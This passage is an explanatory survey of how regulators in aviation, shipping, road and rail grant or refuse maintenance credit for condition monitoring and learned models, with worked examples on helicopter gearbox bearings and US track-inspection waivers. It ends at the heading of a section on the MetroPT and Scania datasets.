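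The documents that operators receive with a supplementary system must state that it brings no safety benefit and that it may not replace any existing task, even in part. In the consultation comments that EASA published, a supplier objected that the statement about safety benefit is false, because extra readings can prompt a repair before a catastrophic failure. The supplier has a point, and it would be more accurate to state that nobody has demonstrated a safety benefit. But the ban on replacing tasks is useful because it stops an operator from gradually coming to depend on a monitor that nobody has tested for that role.

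The American counterpart is Miscellaneous Guidance 15 (MG 15), part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) Advisory Circular 29-2C. According to the FAA's *Certification of Transport Category Rotorcraft*, the circular offers one acceptable way to comply, not the only one. *HUMS* (Lougee, 2002), named after helicopters' health and usage monitoring systems, lists the main elements of MG 15. The applicant rates the criticality of the whole chain from sensor to decision, deals separately with ordinary commercial ground computers, validates the credit, and specifies how people respond to the data. Other protective measures can lower the criticality.

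The European scheme has the same elements in more detail. EASA's explanatory note for the project, *Reduction in accidents caused by failures of critical rotor and rotor drive*, describes the earlier European guidance as insufficient for certifying some uses of vibration monitoring. EASA no longer recognises MG 15 for certifying these systems, so the steps below follow the 2024 text.

### A gearbox bearing, from application to service

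Suppose a manufacturer wants to extend the overhaul interval of a bearing in a helicopter's main gearbox from 2,000 to 3,000 flight hours. The bearing, its inspections and its test results are invented, but the limits come from EASA.

The manufacturer first describes the application by naming the part, the failure, the damage that precedes it, the vibration the damage causes, and the credit it wants. Here the damage is flaking of the raceway, which produces the same kind of vibration signature as a damaged axle bearing.

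Next, the manufacturer rates how severe the bearing's failure would be if nobody detected the damage. The main ratings are major, hazardous and catastrophic. The rating determines how reliable the monitor must be. If this failure is rated hazardous, even a program that only shows coloured rows on an office computer can need the level of assurance appropriate to a hazardous gearbox failure.

The required integrity has two parts. One is a limit on how often, per flight hour, the monitor may fail in a way that hides damage. The other is a development assurance level, a grade for how rigorously engineers must specify, build and check the system, with A the strictest. EASA's worked examples include these combinations:

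| Undetected failure | Other protection | Limit on hidden monitor failures | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Too little to count | 1 per billion flight hours | A |
| Catastrophic | One independent chance to find the damage, or equivalent | 1 per 10 million | B |
| Hazardous | One independent chance | 1 per 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Two or more independent chances | 1 per 10,000 | C |

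The independent chances come from mitigating actions, which are inspections or other monitors that do not depend on the vibration system. For the bearing, technicians could check a magnetic plug that collects metal flakes from the gearbox oil. If flakes appear on the plug at least 60 flight hours before failure, a check every 50 hours guarantees one chance to find them, and a check every 25 hours guarantees two. Checking every 25 hours instead of every 50 would relax the monitor's limit from 1 hidden failure in 100,000 flight hours to 1 in 10,000.

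A manufacturer can also argue that the damage rarely starts. For a hazardous failure, it has to show a rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 flight hours. EASA points out that the records come from bearings that workshops replaced at the old interval. A low rate of damage before 2,000 hours therefore does not show that damage will be equally rare between 2,000 and 3,000 hours, the period the credit adds.

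The level also affects the choice of computer. At level C, an ordinary office computer can process the data if the developer tests the software thoroughly and the operator checks that it works on the operator's machine. Above level C, the operator cannot rely on such a computer without an independent check of its results. This matters for learned models because suppliers often run them on commercial servers.

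#### Enough warning, often enough

The monitor must detect the damage early enough for someone to act. The prognostic interval is the shortest safe operating time between the point at which damage is clearly detectable and the point at which the helicopter is no longer safe. EASA normally wants at least three reviews of the data in that time:

prognostic interval ≥ 3 × maximum interval between data reviews

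Suppose three test bearings run for 120, 260 and 480 hours between detectable damage and failure. The manufacturer takes the shortest time and halves it as a safety margin, which gives a prognostic interval of 60 hours. Staff must review the data at least every 20 hours. If they follow the industry practice of reviewing it every 15 hours, they get four chances to detect the damage. To qualify for the "enhanced" category, which needs fewer tests, the manufacturer would have to guarantee six chances, so reviews could be no more than 10 hours apart.

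A system with perfect recall would therefore still receive no credit if its warnings came only an hour before failure. Several reviews also help only if they don't all fail together. If each review had an independent 90% chance of catching a damaged bearing, three reviews would miss 1 in 1,000, but a loose sensor could cause all three to miss the damage.

EASA sees little prospect of a vibration monitor that can reliably warn pilots to land immediately. It expects manufacturers to prevent such rapid failures through gearbox design. Cockpit alerts are possible for milder responses, such as reducing power or watching other instruments.

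#### What counts as proof

Direct evidence includes service records from similar helicopters with the monitor, tests in which damage develops naturally or engineers introduce it, and trials on a helicopter. Indirect evidence includes the technology's performance elsewhere and models of how the damage produces vibration. An application for credit needs some direct evidence. The number of tests that EASA suggests depends on a class, where class 1 is the most demanding, and on how severe the failure would be:

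| Class of application | Major failure | Hazardous failure | Catastrophic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 tests | 5 tests | 7 tests |
| 2 | 3 tests | 4 tests | 5 tests |
| 3 | 2 tests | 3 tests | 4 tests |

The class depends on how well the manufacturer understands the damage and how much margin there is. In the example, the longest test time is four times the shortest, well within the factor of ten that EASA allows for a simple application. If the indicator also clearly separates damaged from healthy bearings, the bearing belongs in class 2. If the plug check could find the damage on its own, the bearing moves to class 3. The manufacturer then needs three tests of how the damage grows and, in principle, three separate tests of whether the monitor detects it. One test rarely serves both purposes well, because rigs that make damage grow under harsh conditions can distort the vibration.

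Three tests are a very small sample for estimating recall. A monitor with a recall of only 37% would detect three damaged bearings out of three about one time in 20, and one with a recall of 65% would detect seven out of seven about as often. To show a recall of at least 95% with the usual 95% confidence by counting successes, a manufacturer would need 59 detections in 59 tests.

EASA doesn't ask for this kind of count. Instead, engineers measure how much the indicator rises when a bearing is damaged, allow for noise and differences between helicopters, add a safety factor, and check that even the worst case clearly exceeds the threshold. Each test then provides much more information, but the method depends on knowing why the indicator rises. Bearing damage has a well-understood vibration pattern, so the argument is reasonable for a conventional indicator, but it is less convincing for a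 learned model whose score nobody can trace to the damage.

#### The first years in service

During the controlled service introduction that follows approval, the manufacturer checks its assumptions against data from working helicopters. The recommended minimum is eight helicopters, two operators, two years and 5,000 flight hours. The full credit can apply from the start if the evidence was strong enough at approval. Otherwise, EASA may grant part of it, or none, until the service data are available. The manufacturer might get 2,400 hours at first and need a separate approval for 3,000.

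False alarms should stay below 1 per 1,000 flight hours across the fleet, and more than one alert in five should need maintenance work. EASA calls these alerts alarms, whereas on a railway an alarm usually requires immediate action. The one-in-five target is much stricter than the 0.94% in the earlier rail example, and a monitor can meet it only if it very rarely flags sound parts.

The trial period is a good test of data gaps, false alarms and workload, but it is a weak test of missed faults. If damage starts on average once in 10,000 flight hours, a 5,000-hour trial could easily end without a damaged bearing. The target is to identify 100% of damaged parts, but EASA applies it only if damage occurs, and also accepts detection by a mitigating action such as the plug check. A 5,000-hour trial is also too short to confirm a limit of one hidden monitor failure in 100,000 hours.

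EASA approves the credit as part of certification. If findings in service cast doubt on the assumptions, the manufacturer must assess the effect and, where needed, report to the authority, which can restrict the credit or order inspections. If the monitor on one helicopter breaks down, the operator must repair it within a set time or suspend the credit for that helicopter and return to the maintenance procedures for one without a monitor.

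### Airliners: approval in two stages

Meissner, Pohya and colleagues (2025) write in their review, *Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation*, that large aeroplanes have no equivalent of the helicopter scheme. They consider the lack of guidance one reason airlines use health monitoring mainly on non-critical systems or to avoid unplanned breakdowns. They also report that maintenance makes up as much as 20% of an airline's direct operating cost and that most scheduled inspections find no defect. They work at the German Aerospace Center, Airbus and Delta Air Lines, and the two companies would save money if monitoring replaced inspections. An inspection that rarely finds anything can still be worth keeping if its purpose is to catch a rare and dangerous defect.

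In the United States, the FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (Advisory Circular 43-218, 2022) covers the operator's side of the process. First, the company that holds the design approval, usually the manufacturer, gets the monitoring system "certified for credit". The airline then applies to use it in its own maintenance programme, and the FAA authorises this by issuing operations specification D302. The airline must give at least 90 days' notice.

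The FAA's simplest example of monitoring is tyre pressure. An airline needs credit if it wants to rely on the sensor reading alone to decide that the tyres are safe, but not if a technician checks the pressure with a gauge and the reading is only extra information. The FAA calls this decision an airworthiness determination, and the person who makes it needs the appropriate mechanic's or repairman's certificate. An airline may hire another company to run the programme, but the airline remains responsible for the result.

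Here too, how critical the monitoring is depends on the system being monitored. Monitoring that fulfils a regulatory requirement counts as critical by default. The FAA also expects ground equipment to be as accurate and trustworthy as the rest of the monitoring chain, since people act on what it displays.

The evidence for the first stage is the manufacturer's certification data. The circular does not prescribe a number of tests. For the second stage, the airline shows that it can use the system as certified. It submits the intended use of the data, the required transmission speed and sampling rate, security measures, training plans and a procedure for missing data. If readings fail to arrive, a technician may have to do the old manual inspection, so the airline has to keep the tools and skills for it even though it is seldom done.

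Monitoring may not replace the check on a required inspection item, which is maintenance work that a second qualified person must inspect because a mistake could endanger the aircraft. Monitoring can show that a part is wearing out, but a normal reading after a repair does not show that the mechanic fitted every locking pin.

Airlines can adjust alert levels. In the FAA's example of an earlier alert, the manufacturer might set a brake's alert at 2% wear remaining, and the airline might remove the brake at 5% to avoid a more expensive repair. An airline can relax a level that its approved programme depends on only through its reliability programme, and only for a system that is certified for credit.

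An airline may have monitored and unmonitored aircraft of the same type. If a mechanic moves a part from a monitored aircraft to an unmonitored one, it may immediately be overdue for inspection, because monitoring had allowed it to stay in service safely past its old inspection date. The FAA suggests tracking such parts or keeping them separate.

Operators without a formal system for analysing maintenance performance must have a way to report two kinds of error to the manufacturer and the FAA: faults that the monitor should have detected but didn't, and detections that a workshop could not confirm. As on the railways, missed faults are harder to record, and each inspection that an operator drops removes a chance to discover one.

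The FAA issues the authorisation and can amend or withdraw it. An airline must continue to meet the conditions of D302 to keep the credit, so an approval based on a well-staffed monitoring office does not cover that office if it later loses its staff.

#### How monitoring enters the maintenance programme

Most of an airliner's scheduled maintenance tasks come from a method called MSG-3. Specialists from the manufacturer, airlines and authorities consider how each system can fail and what would happen if it did, then choose a task and an interval. The results go into a maintenance review board report, on which airlines base their own programmes. Under the newer provisions for aircraft health monitoring, the specialists first choose a conventional task, then consider whether monitoring could replace all or part of it.

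Choosing the conventional task first means that the group has to state exactly what the inspection was meant to find before anyone proposes replacing it, and that the task remains available if the monitor fails. Meissner and colleagues report that the airline association IATA wants operators to be free to opt out of monitoring, which also requires a conventional task as a fallback. Keeping that task limits the savings but preserves an independent way to find the defect.

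Monitoring can also change what an interval measures. An EASA issue paper (2023) allows intervals for helicopter tasks to depend on data from a monitoring system certified for credit, such as the power that has passed through a gearbox, instead of flight hours alone. If two helicopters have each flown 1,000 hours, one carrying passengers and the other lifting heavy loads, a usage-based interval would bring the second into the workshop sooner. This method doesn't require detecting damage, but an error in the usage record could leave a worn part in service.

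Regulators and manufacturers still struggle to decide how critical some of these uses are. *Criticality Determination of HUMS Applications for Life-Adjustment* (2024) identifies the lack of a clear method as an obstacle to extending the lives of helicopter parts, and proposes one based on the part's original design data. SAE's *ARP7122 Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (2025), an industry standard, sets out a general process with a checklist for commercial and military vehicles. Like the helicopter scheme, it matches the integrity of the monitoring to the consequences of failure. Following the standard may make an application easier to assess, but the authority still decides whether to grant the credit.

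### Learned models under the aviation rules

EASA's helicopter guidance already accepts alerts from algorithms that combine several indicators, and it explicitly mentions machine learning. Such an algorithm is typically an anomaly detector trained on the history of one helicopter or a whole fleet. If the manufacturer wants credit for the model, the model must pass the same demonstration as a fixed threshold. The manufacturer must also tell staff what to do when the model and the threshold disagree.

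A model that has not gone through this demonstration counts as supplementary. EASA does not allow staff to rely on it for credit, either directly or when deciding how to handle an alert. A technician may not dismiss a threshold alert because an unvalidated model scores the gearbox as normal. Without this rule, a model introduced to reduce false alarms could cause missed faults even though it had no formal role.

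A learned model may be hard to approve on the evidence that suffices for a threshold. The suggested numbers of tests are meant for systems that use no new processing technique without a track record. A model trained on 20 indicators might distinguish damaged bearings from sound ones by a quirk of the test rig, and three more tests on the same rig would not reveal this. The manufacturer would probably need more tests, more data from working helicopters, or a way to show which vibration features most affect the score.

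EASA expects the organisation supporting a monitor to review its alert criteria periodically and to change them through a controlled process. Retraining a model amounts to changing these criteria. Engineers could run the recorded vibration from the original tests through each new version. This would take little effort and would show whether the model still detected the damage whose detection justified the credit, but not whether it handled other forms of damage equally well.

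EASA's wider rules on AI are a separate project. NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment from November 2025, contains general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and is part of the agency's response to the AI Act. It covers both AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team, so a maintenance model is not exempt just because a technician makes the decision. The agency's earlier concept paper on machine learning included maintenance examples, such as a model that predicts corrosion from how an aircraft has flown. The notice does not permit airlines to drop inspections, because it only opens a consultation. EASA planned a further proposal to fit the general specifications into the rules for each part of aviation.

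The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been drafting a joint process standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for aviation products that contain machine learning. Conventional software standards rely on engineers tracing code back to written requirements, which they can't do for a model's learned parameters. The joint standard instead focuses on the model's operating conditions, the data, the training process and the tests of the finished model. It is meant for models that engineers train and freeze before use, not models that keep learning in service. A maintenance model that its supplier retrains every year could fit this approach if each version is frozen and checked separately.

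The two efforts cover how to build and assess a learned model, whereas maintenance credit concerns the task the model replaces. A developer could follow the joint standard fully and still produce a bearing model that gives too little warning for a 20-hour review interval.

### Ships: the surveyor who may still ask to look inside

For merchant ships, the approval comes from a classification society, which sets technical rules for hulls and machinery and surveys ships against them. Under the usual survey arrangements, the crew opens up important machines in turn so that each is examined about every five years. Opening a sound machine takes time and can introduce faults, such as dirt in a bearing or a badly fitted seal.

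UR Z27, a common requirement of the International Association of Classification Societies, covers schemes in which condition monitoring affects the scope or frequency of these surveys. The shipowner proposes which machines to include, and the society approves the scheme. For a pump, the surveyor might accept vibration and oil results instead of having the crew take it apart. As with helicopters, the owner needs approval only if the readings will replace an examination, and can monitor the same pump without it to plan repairs.

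The owner has to provide readings from the machine in good condition, limits for each measurement, continuing records, and evidence that the crew can use the equipment. This is less demanding than the helicopter scheme, which requires evidence from damaged parts. Readings from a healthy pump show what is normal, but not how early a cracked bearing would raise them. The lighter requirement is partly reasonable, because many ships have standby pumps and a crew on board who can respond. But a single main engine has no backup, and losing it near a coast can be dangerous.

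The society continues to supervise the scheme after approving it. A surveyor audits it every year and can still have a machine opened if its records or condition give cause for concern. If the owner runs the scheme badly, the society can cancel it, and the machines return to ordinary surveys.

### Road vehicles: prediction without a credit

Road vehicles have no comparable system of maintenance credit. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars and trucks, deals with hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO/TR 9839, a technical report from 2023, relates predictive maintenance to that standard's hardware part. For example, a power transistor in an electric steering system may degrade measurably before it fails. If the vehicle detects the change and a workshop replaces the unit in time, the driver never experiences the failure.

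ISO/TR 9839 is a technical report and sets no requirements, so no authority grants or withdraws credits under it. The manufacturer decides whether the prediction supports its own safety case, the documented argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. To decide this, the manufacturer would need data on how the component ages, how reliably the measurement reveals the ageing, and how long the component lasts after the warning. These correspond to damage growth, detection and warning time in the helicopter scheme, but there is no regulator's table of minimum tests.

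Car manufacturers also have less control over whether anyone acts on a warning. An airline is not allowed to fly an aircraft with an overdue mandatory task, but a car owner can drive for months with a service message on the dashboard. A safety case that assumes prompt repair is therefore weak unless the vehicle can also limit its speed, switch to a backup or prevent itself from starting.

Many of the parts that truck operators most want to monitor, such as wheel bearings and air compressors, are mechanical and largely outside ISO 26262. Periodic roadworthiness tests remain compulsory in the EU whatever a model predicts. Between those tests, the manufacturer recommends service intervals and the operator decides whether to follow them. A truck maker can generally lengthen an interval based on a learned model without applying to anyone for maintenance credit.

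## Rail: when automated track inspection replaces inspectors

US railroads have less freedom over track inspection than truck makers have over service intervals. Federal rules require a person to inspect busy main lines twice a week, on foot or from a slow vehicle, and a railroad needs a waiver from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to inspect less often. Since 2018 the large freight railroads have asked for waivers to replace some of these inspections with automated measurement. Helicopter manufacturers make a similar request when they apply for maintenance credit, but the FRA has no table of required tests. The agency, the railroads, the unions and a federal appeals court have therefore had to argue about what evidence is sufficient.

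### What the machine measures and what the inspector sees

Most of the dispute concerns track geometry systems, which use lasers and other sensors on a rail vehicle to measure the distance between the rails, the difference in height between them, and how straight and level they are. Software compares the readings with the legal limits for the track's class, which determines how fast trains may run. The limits are fixed, and the system needs no training data. A learned model would raise the same question of what a cancelled inspection would have found.

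The FRA proposed minimum standards for automated track inspection systems in the Federal Register (2024). The sensors would have to sit within three feet of a wheel carrying at least 10,000 pounds, take a reading at least every two feet, and agree to within an eighth of an inch on repeated runs, which no inspector can match by eye. The weight matters because rails on weak ties can look correctly spaced until a train pushes them apart. Some systems ride unattended on ordinary freight trains, so they can measure often without closing the line.

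In the same proposal, the FRA called geometry measurement "not a substitute for visual track inspections", because inspectors look for many things besides geometry. According to The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, the inspectors' union says the machines miss problems such as shifting ballast, vegetation, cracked rails and rotten ties, as well as combinations of small defects that could together derail a train. The railroads' trade body, the Association of American Railroads (AAR, 2025), agrees that people are best at checking vegetation and turnouts, where one track branches from another, but argues that faults in ties and ballast usually show up as geometry defects.

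That is probably true eventually, since enough rotten ties will let the rails spread, but the machine then finds the problem later than an inspector who could see the rot. The two sides mainly disagree about how often a person has to inspect the track. Stephen Gordon (2025), the AAR's lawyer, argues in its petition to the FRA, *TGMS Waiver Petition*, that a person can inspect less often because the conditions that geometry systems miss develop slowly.

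Suppose a joint between two rails becomes dangerous 14 days after damage is first visible, and each inspection has an independent 50% chance of catching the damage.

| Visual inspections | Chances to catch it in 14 days | Share of such defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Twice a week | 4 | 6% |
| Once a week | 2 | 25% |
| Twice a month | 1 at most | 50% or more |

If each inspection caught 90% of such defects, two weekly visits would miss only 1%. If the damage took six months to become dangerous, any of these schedules would probably be enough. Gordon's petition gives neither the growth rates nor the inspectors' detection rate.

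### From a test line to a court order

The Long Island Rail Road, a commuter line, has replaced some visual inspections with measurement under a waiver that dates from 1974. It does one visual inspection a week and runs a staffed geometry car every quarter. The freight railroads wanted to do this on a much larger scale, with unattended systems.

In November 2018 the FRA let BNSF, one of the largest freight railroads, test reduced visual inspections on 1,348 miles of track in Nebraska and Wyoming. The track workers' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), challenged the approval, and the D.C. Circuit (2019), a federal appeals court, rejected the challenge. Other large railroads ran their own test programmes. BNSF then asked to extend the method gradually to its whole network. In January 2021 the FRA gave it a five-year waiver for the test territory and the 4,635-mile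 route between Chicago and Los Angeles, and set conditions under which BNSF could ask to add more track.

BNSF asked for another 4,717 miles that June, mostly on the route between Chicago and Seattle. The FRA refused in March 2022 because an advisory committee of railroads, unions and other parties was still working on a recommendation. It turned down a similar request from Norfolk Southern the same year. BNSF challenged the refusal of its own request in the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court. In *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, Judge Smith (2023) wrote for the court that the agency had "barely articulated any basis at all", and the court gave it 100 days to decide again.

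In its second, much longer refusal, the FRA pointed out that automated inspection cannot directly detect problems with drainage, vegetation, crossties, switches or joint bars (the plates that bolt rail ends together). It also faulted BNSF for not showing that a wider waiver would improve safety. The court rejected this refusal as well in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2024), a second ruling by Judge Smith, and ordered the FRA to expand the waiver. By then the advisory committee had given up without making a recommendation.

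Part of the case depended on the legal test for granting a waiver. The law lets the FRA grant one that is "in the public interest and consistent with railroad safety", but the FRA had required an improvement in safety. A change that leaves safety unchanged can meet the law's test but would fail the FRA's.

The court agreed with the FRA that the right comparison is between automated inspection with all the visual inspections and automated inspection with fewer of them, because a railroad may run geometry systems at any time without a waiver. But the judges did not find the two equally safe. They ruled against the FRA because it had known in 2021 that the systems could not detect some defects, had granted the first waiver anyway, and had not explained why it now took a different view.

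Judge Graves agreed that the refusal was unlawful but disagreed that the court should order the expansion. He read the 2021 conditions as permission to ask for more territory, not a guarantee of getting it, and thought the FRA could reasonably have argued that some safety problems take years to appear. His reading seems more natural to me as a matter of safety regulation, but the majority's prevailed. Regulators now have good reason to define success carefully at the start of a trial. If success means fewer geometry defects, a railroad can meet the condition without anyone having checked what happened to other kinds of defects.

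### What the industry asked for and what it got

In April 2025 the AAR petitioned for a waiver that any of its members could use. The FRA received 34 public comments and granted part of the request on 5 December 2025. The decision letter from the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) sets these conditions:

| | AAR's request | FRA's waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Twice a month | Once a week |
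| Geometry run | Monthly | Monthly |
| Geometry defects per 100 miles tested | At most 4.0 | At most 2.0 |
| Serious geometry defects per 100 miles | At most 0.2 | At most 0.1 |
| Time to respond to a defect | 72 hours after the run | 24 hours after notification |
| Time to respond to a serious defect | 48 hours after the run | Immediately on notification |
| If the defect rate is too high | Return to normal inspections after two months | Return to them the next inspection week |

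A defect is serious here if trains must slow down by two or more track classes. A qualified person has to review all the data, and staff must check every defect on site.

The FRA's response times are much shorter than the AAR's, but they start later. The AAR's would start with the inspection run. The FRA's start once the qualified person has validated the data, which must be done promptly and without unreasonable delay but has no fixed deadline. If validation took three days, a railroad could respond later under the FRA's rule than under the AAR's. The FRA's 2024 proposal would have allowed one hour from the moment the sensors passed the defect, and the agency expected railroads to need 94 more maintenance workers to meet that limit.

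Railroads also choose how to group their lines when they calculate the defect rate. Suppose a group has five lines of 100 miles each, four with one defect and the fifth with six. The group averages exactly 2.0 defects per 100 miles, so the fifth line can keep its reduced inspections despite having three times the permitted rate. The FRA does prohibit one way of manipulating the figures, in which a railroad slows all its trains just before a geometry run, which relaxes the limits, and then restores the speed without repairing anything.

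The larger weakness is that both defect rates count only geometry defects. If rotten ties or broken joint bars became more common after a railroad halved its visual inspections, the rates might not change, and in that case the automatic return to normal inspections would not happen. Someone at the FRA would have to notice the problem in the monthly reports, which list visual findings and derailments, or during the agency's own inspections. The FRA can pause a railroad's waiver over safety concerns, even when the railroad has met every condition.

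The waiver lasts five years, and after the first year the FRA will consider whether to allow even fewer inspections. FreightWaves' *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* reported that the railroad CSX planned to start on 1 July 2026, on more than 3,000 route miles. Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect on 2 August on its line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). Four trains derailed near the town that year, two of them after the waiver took effect. Norfolk Southern says it has kept all its visual inspections in the region and uses the machines only as a supplement, so these derailments are not evidence against the waiver.

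BNSF's separate waiver was due to expire on 19 January 2026, and the company asked for six more months, according to PolicyRisk. The unions' umbrella group, TTD (2026), opposed the extension. Even without it, BNSF could use the new waiver, because the FRA made that available to all railroads.

### What the defect figures prove

Judge Smith's 2023 opinion repeats BNSF's figures of 0.01 defects found per 100 miles by manual inspection and 4.54 by automated inspection. These presumably cover only geometry defects, since 0.01 would be implausibly low for everything an inspector reports. By these figures, automated inspection is far better at finding the defects it can measure.

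Gordon also reports a fall over time. Track in the test programmes and waivers had 3.08 geometry defects per 100 miles beforehand and 0.24 over the life of the programmes, a drop of 92%. This is good evidence that frequent measurement, followed by repairs, improves track geometry, but much weaker evidence that inspectors can come less often, because several railroads never went below the required number of visual inspections during their tests. The FRA states in its decision letter that data from a railroad that has not reduced its inspections cannot show that reducing them is safe. The same will apply to Norfolk Southern's results from Altoona.

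The track that the railroads chose for the tests was also already better than average. The industry averaged 5.91 defects per 100 miles, nearly twice the rate on the test track. Both rates exceed the FRA's limit of 2.0, so many lines will need repairs before they qualify for the waiver. This is an advantage of the waiver because it gives railroads a reason to improve their track geometry first.

The unions rely on a different number, BMWED's claim that automated inspection can detect only 26% of track defects and that only a human can detect the other 74%. These percentages appear to be based on a count of defect types. TTD's *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025) puts the number of types that inspectors check at 23, and a letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2025) puts the number that do not concern geometry at 17, which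 is 74% of 23. The percentages therefore give every type equal weight, regardless of how common or dangerous it is, and do not mean that the machines would miss three-quarters of the defects on a real line.

The answer depends on how many dangerous defects inspectors find on the second visit of the week that neither the first visit nor the machine would have detected in time. The FRA's monthly reports could eventually provide an estimate, because railroads must record the date and reason for each visual inspection and the type of each defect.

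Human inspectors also miss defects. Three people died when a passenger train derailed near Joplin, Montana, in 2021, on track with worn rail and other defects. Federal investigators concluded that the BNSF inspector had probably missed them because of his workload, according to The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*. The railroads could fairly argue that fewer routine visits would give inspectors time to examine more closely the places where the data show possible problems. That benefit depends on the railroad keeping its inspectors, which the waiver does not require.

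### Britain and Switzerland: software that looks at pictures

In Britain, Network Rail uses a system that comes closer to doing an inspector's job. Its measurement trains carry cameras and lasers for plain line pattern recognition, which covers track without switches or crossings. Switches and crossings still need other inspections. The software flags possible defects in the images, such as missing rail fastenings. Trained staff then check the images and pass confirmed defects to maintenance crews. Network Rail has used the system to reduce foot patrols, which also keeps people away from moving trains.

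As with unflagged bearings, this review catches false alarms but not missed faults. A railway can partly fix this by having staff regularly examine a random sample of images that the software passed as sound. The sample would have to be large to catch rare defects, so it makes sense to take more images from places where a miss would be most dangerous.

The diagnostic trains of Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) carry geometry instruments and cameras on the same vehicle. Defect counts from different railways are hard to compare. SBB's figures in Le News, up to 1,500 defects in 2,000 km, work out to up to about 120 per 100 miles, more than 25 times BNSF's 4.54. This does not mean Swiss track is 25 times worse, because SBB's count includes visible damage and is mostly made up of minor defects, whereas the American count covers geometry beyond a legal limit. A threshold such as the FRA's 2.0 can therefore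 be interpreted only alongside its definition of a defect.

### The European test for a significant change

EU law has no general rule on how often a person must look at the track. The infrastructure manager, the organisation responsible for the track, sets the intervals in its maintenance plan, subject to national rules. It may therefore be able to drop an inspection without a waiver, but it must still treat this as a change to the railway under Regulation (EU) 402/2013, the common safety method for risk evaluation and assessment.

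Suppose an infrastructure manager inspects a line twice a week and wants to replace one inspection with a learned model that examines camera images. It first has to ask whether the change affects safety, which this one clearly does. If no national rule settles whether the change is significant, it uses expert judgement and six criteria:

| Criterion | Dropping one of two weekly inspections |
|---|---|
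| Worst credible consequence, given other safeguards | Derailment; the remaining inspection is a safeguard |
| Novelty | High for the company's first learned model |
| Complexity | Moderate; software, reviewers and repair crews must all respond in time |
| Difficulty of monitoring the change | High for missed defects, because fewer people are looking |
| Difficulty of reversing it | Low at first; higher once inspectors have left |
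| Earlier changes judged not significant | Depends on how often the company has already cut inspections |

On these criteria the change is probably significant. The last criterion helps guard against gradual dependence on a monitor, because a company cannot assess each small cut in isolation. However, the company itself decides whether the change is significant. It must document its reasons, and the national safety authority may review them later.

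For a significant change, the company identifies the hazards and shows that each risk is acceptable. It can do this by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the new arrangement with a similar one that is already acceptably safe, or estimating the risk explicitly. An independent assessment body then checks how the company applied the process. A suitable code of practice is unlikely to exist for a new learned model, and a comparison with another railway's model would need similar track, traffic, cameras and defects. The company may therefore have to estimate the risk explicitly.

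The earlier example gives a simple version of that estimate. Going from two inspections a week to one removes two of the four chances to catch a defect that becomes dangerous in 14 days. If each inspection misses a share *m* of such defects, and the errors are independent, the two lost inspections would have caught 1 − *m*² of the defects the remaining two miss. To leave the risk unchanged, the model has to catch that share of them within the 14 days. If inspectors miss half the defects each time, the model needs a recall of 75%. If they miss one in ten, it needs 99%.

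Inspection frequency matters as much as recall. A measurement train that runs every 30 days has about a 47% chance of passing during a given 14-day period, so even a perfect model on that train could not replace the lost inspections for defects that give only 14 days' warning. It could replace them for defects that give several months' warning, so an estimate has to treat the types of defect separately.

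### Safety integrity levels

European rail engineers use safety integrity levels (SILs) to specify how dependable an electronic safety function must be. SIL 1 allows at most about one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and SIL 4, the strictest level, allows at most about one in 100 million hours. The standards also require stricter development methods at higher levels, because engineers cannot measure software errors the way they measure relay wear. Signalling that keeps trains apart commonly needs SIL 4, while an office program that suggests where to inspect the track often has no SIL.

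Suppose a safety argument relies on an image model that misses 5% of dangerous defects, and 20 such defects appear on the line each year. The model misses one a year, or one in 8,760 hours, which is more than ten times the maximum rate allowed for SIL 1. The comparison is rough because the standards mainly cover equipment failures, whereas a model can miss a defect while working as designed, and because the yearly number depends on the length of the line. But it shows why high recall alone cannot support a claim that the model makes human inspection unnecessary. The argument also needs other safeguards, such as the remaining weekly inspection, and they have to stay in place.

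### Vehicles and the company in charge of their maintenance

Under Regulation (EU) 2019/779, an entity in charge of maintenance is responsible for maintaining trains and wagons. This can be the train operator, the wagon's owner or a specialist company. The regulation divides the entity's work into four functions: managing the whole system, developing the maintenance instructions, deciding when vehicles go to the workshop, and carrying out the work. The entity may outsource every function except management, but it remains responsible for the result.

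A bearing model can affect several of these functions. If it only changes the order in which wagons reach the workshop, it influences when maintenance happens. If the entity uses it to lengthen the interval between bearing inspections, it becomes part of the maintenance instructions, and the entity needs evidence that the new interval is safe. The regulation particularly emphasises safety-critical components, whose single failure could credibly lead directly to a serious accident, and an axle bearing can be one of these. If a supplier runs the model, the entity again needs a contract that gives it access to records of missed faults, false alarms and model changes.

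### The British regulator's plan

Britain kept a version of Regulation 402/2013 after leaving the EU, so a change like the one above would go through a similar test there. The British rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), has published a Safe AI Innovation Action Plan. According to the ORR's *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI*, one of the first steps would be to clarify the safety risks of AI and what the ORR expects from companies. The ORR promised to do this by the end of September 2026, in a digital safety strategy and a chapter on the health and safety risks of digital systems.

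The ORR also plans to explore using AI in its own work, including the checks that trains and infrastructure can safely operate together. For track inspection, the most useful guidance would specify how much evidence on missed defects the ORR expects from companies before they withdraw a patrol, and whether they must keep enough trained inspectors to bring it back.

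## Data quality and drift: metro compressors in Porto and Scania trucks

An operator needs sound measurements and good records of past faults to find out how many defects a model misses. Most companies keep both private, partly because fault records reveal how often their products fail. Two public datasets from working fleets are exceptions. MetroPT covers air compressors on metro trains in Porto, Portugal, and SCANIA Component X covers an unnamed engine part on heavy trucks. Researchers have trained models on both, but some of the results are weaker than they appear from the scores, for reasons that can be found in the records.

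### Porto: one compressor, three failures

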